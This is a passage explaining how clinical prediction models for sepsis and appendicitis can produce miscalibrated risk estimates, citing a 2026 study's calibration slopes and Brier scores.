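The sepsis model's problem came to light in a similar way to the Leeds program's. The model kept producing scores in the usual form, and researchers discovered how poor they were only by comparing them with patients' outcomes. A hospital with electronic records can make this comparison for tens of thousands of patients without asking anyone to fill in a form, which the Leeds program's users could not do. The causes may differ, however, because a hospital's definition of sepsis, and when it considers sepsis to have begun, can considerably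 change a model's measured accuracy.

A program's probabilities can also be wrong when the program stays at the same hospital. *Clinical Scores and Machine Learning at Matched Variable Domains in Acute Appendicitis* (2026) tested machine-learning models on 761 patients, 178 of whom had confirmed appendicitis. The simplest model used only symptoms, and later ones added more information, eventually including CT scans. In each round, the study tested the models on patients left out of training, who came from the same group as the training patients, not from another hospital.

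All five models overestimated the risk of appendicitis, although for one the error could have been due to chance. The symptom-only model overstated the odds by a factor of about 1.6. According to the study, the cause was a training choice to give extra weight to patients with appendicitis because they were the minority. One of the models that used CT findings also made predictions that were too extreme. Based on its calibration slope alone, a predicted risk of 99% would correspond to an actual risk of about 97%.

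The study also calculated Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, so zero is perfect. The model with the most information had the best score, 0.017, compared with 0.121 for the model that used symptoms alone. But someone choosing among the five models by Brier score would have picked the one that overstated the odds the most, by a factor of about 2.2.
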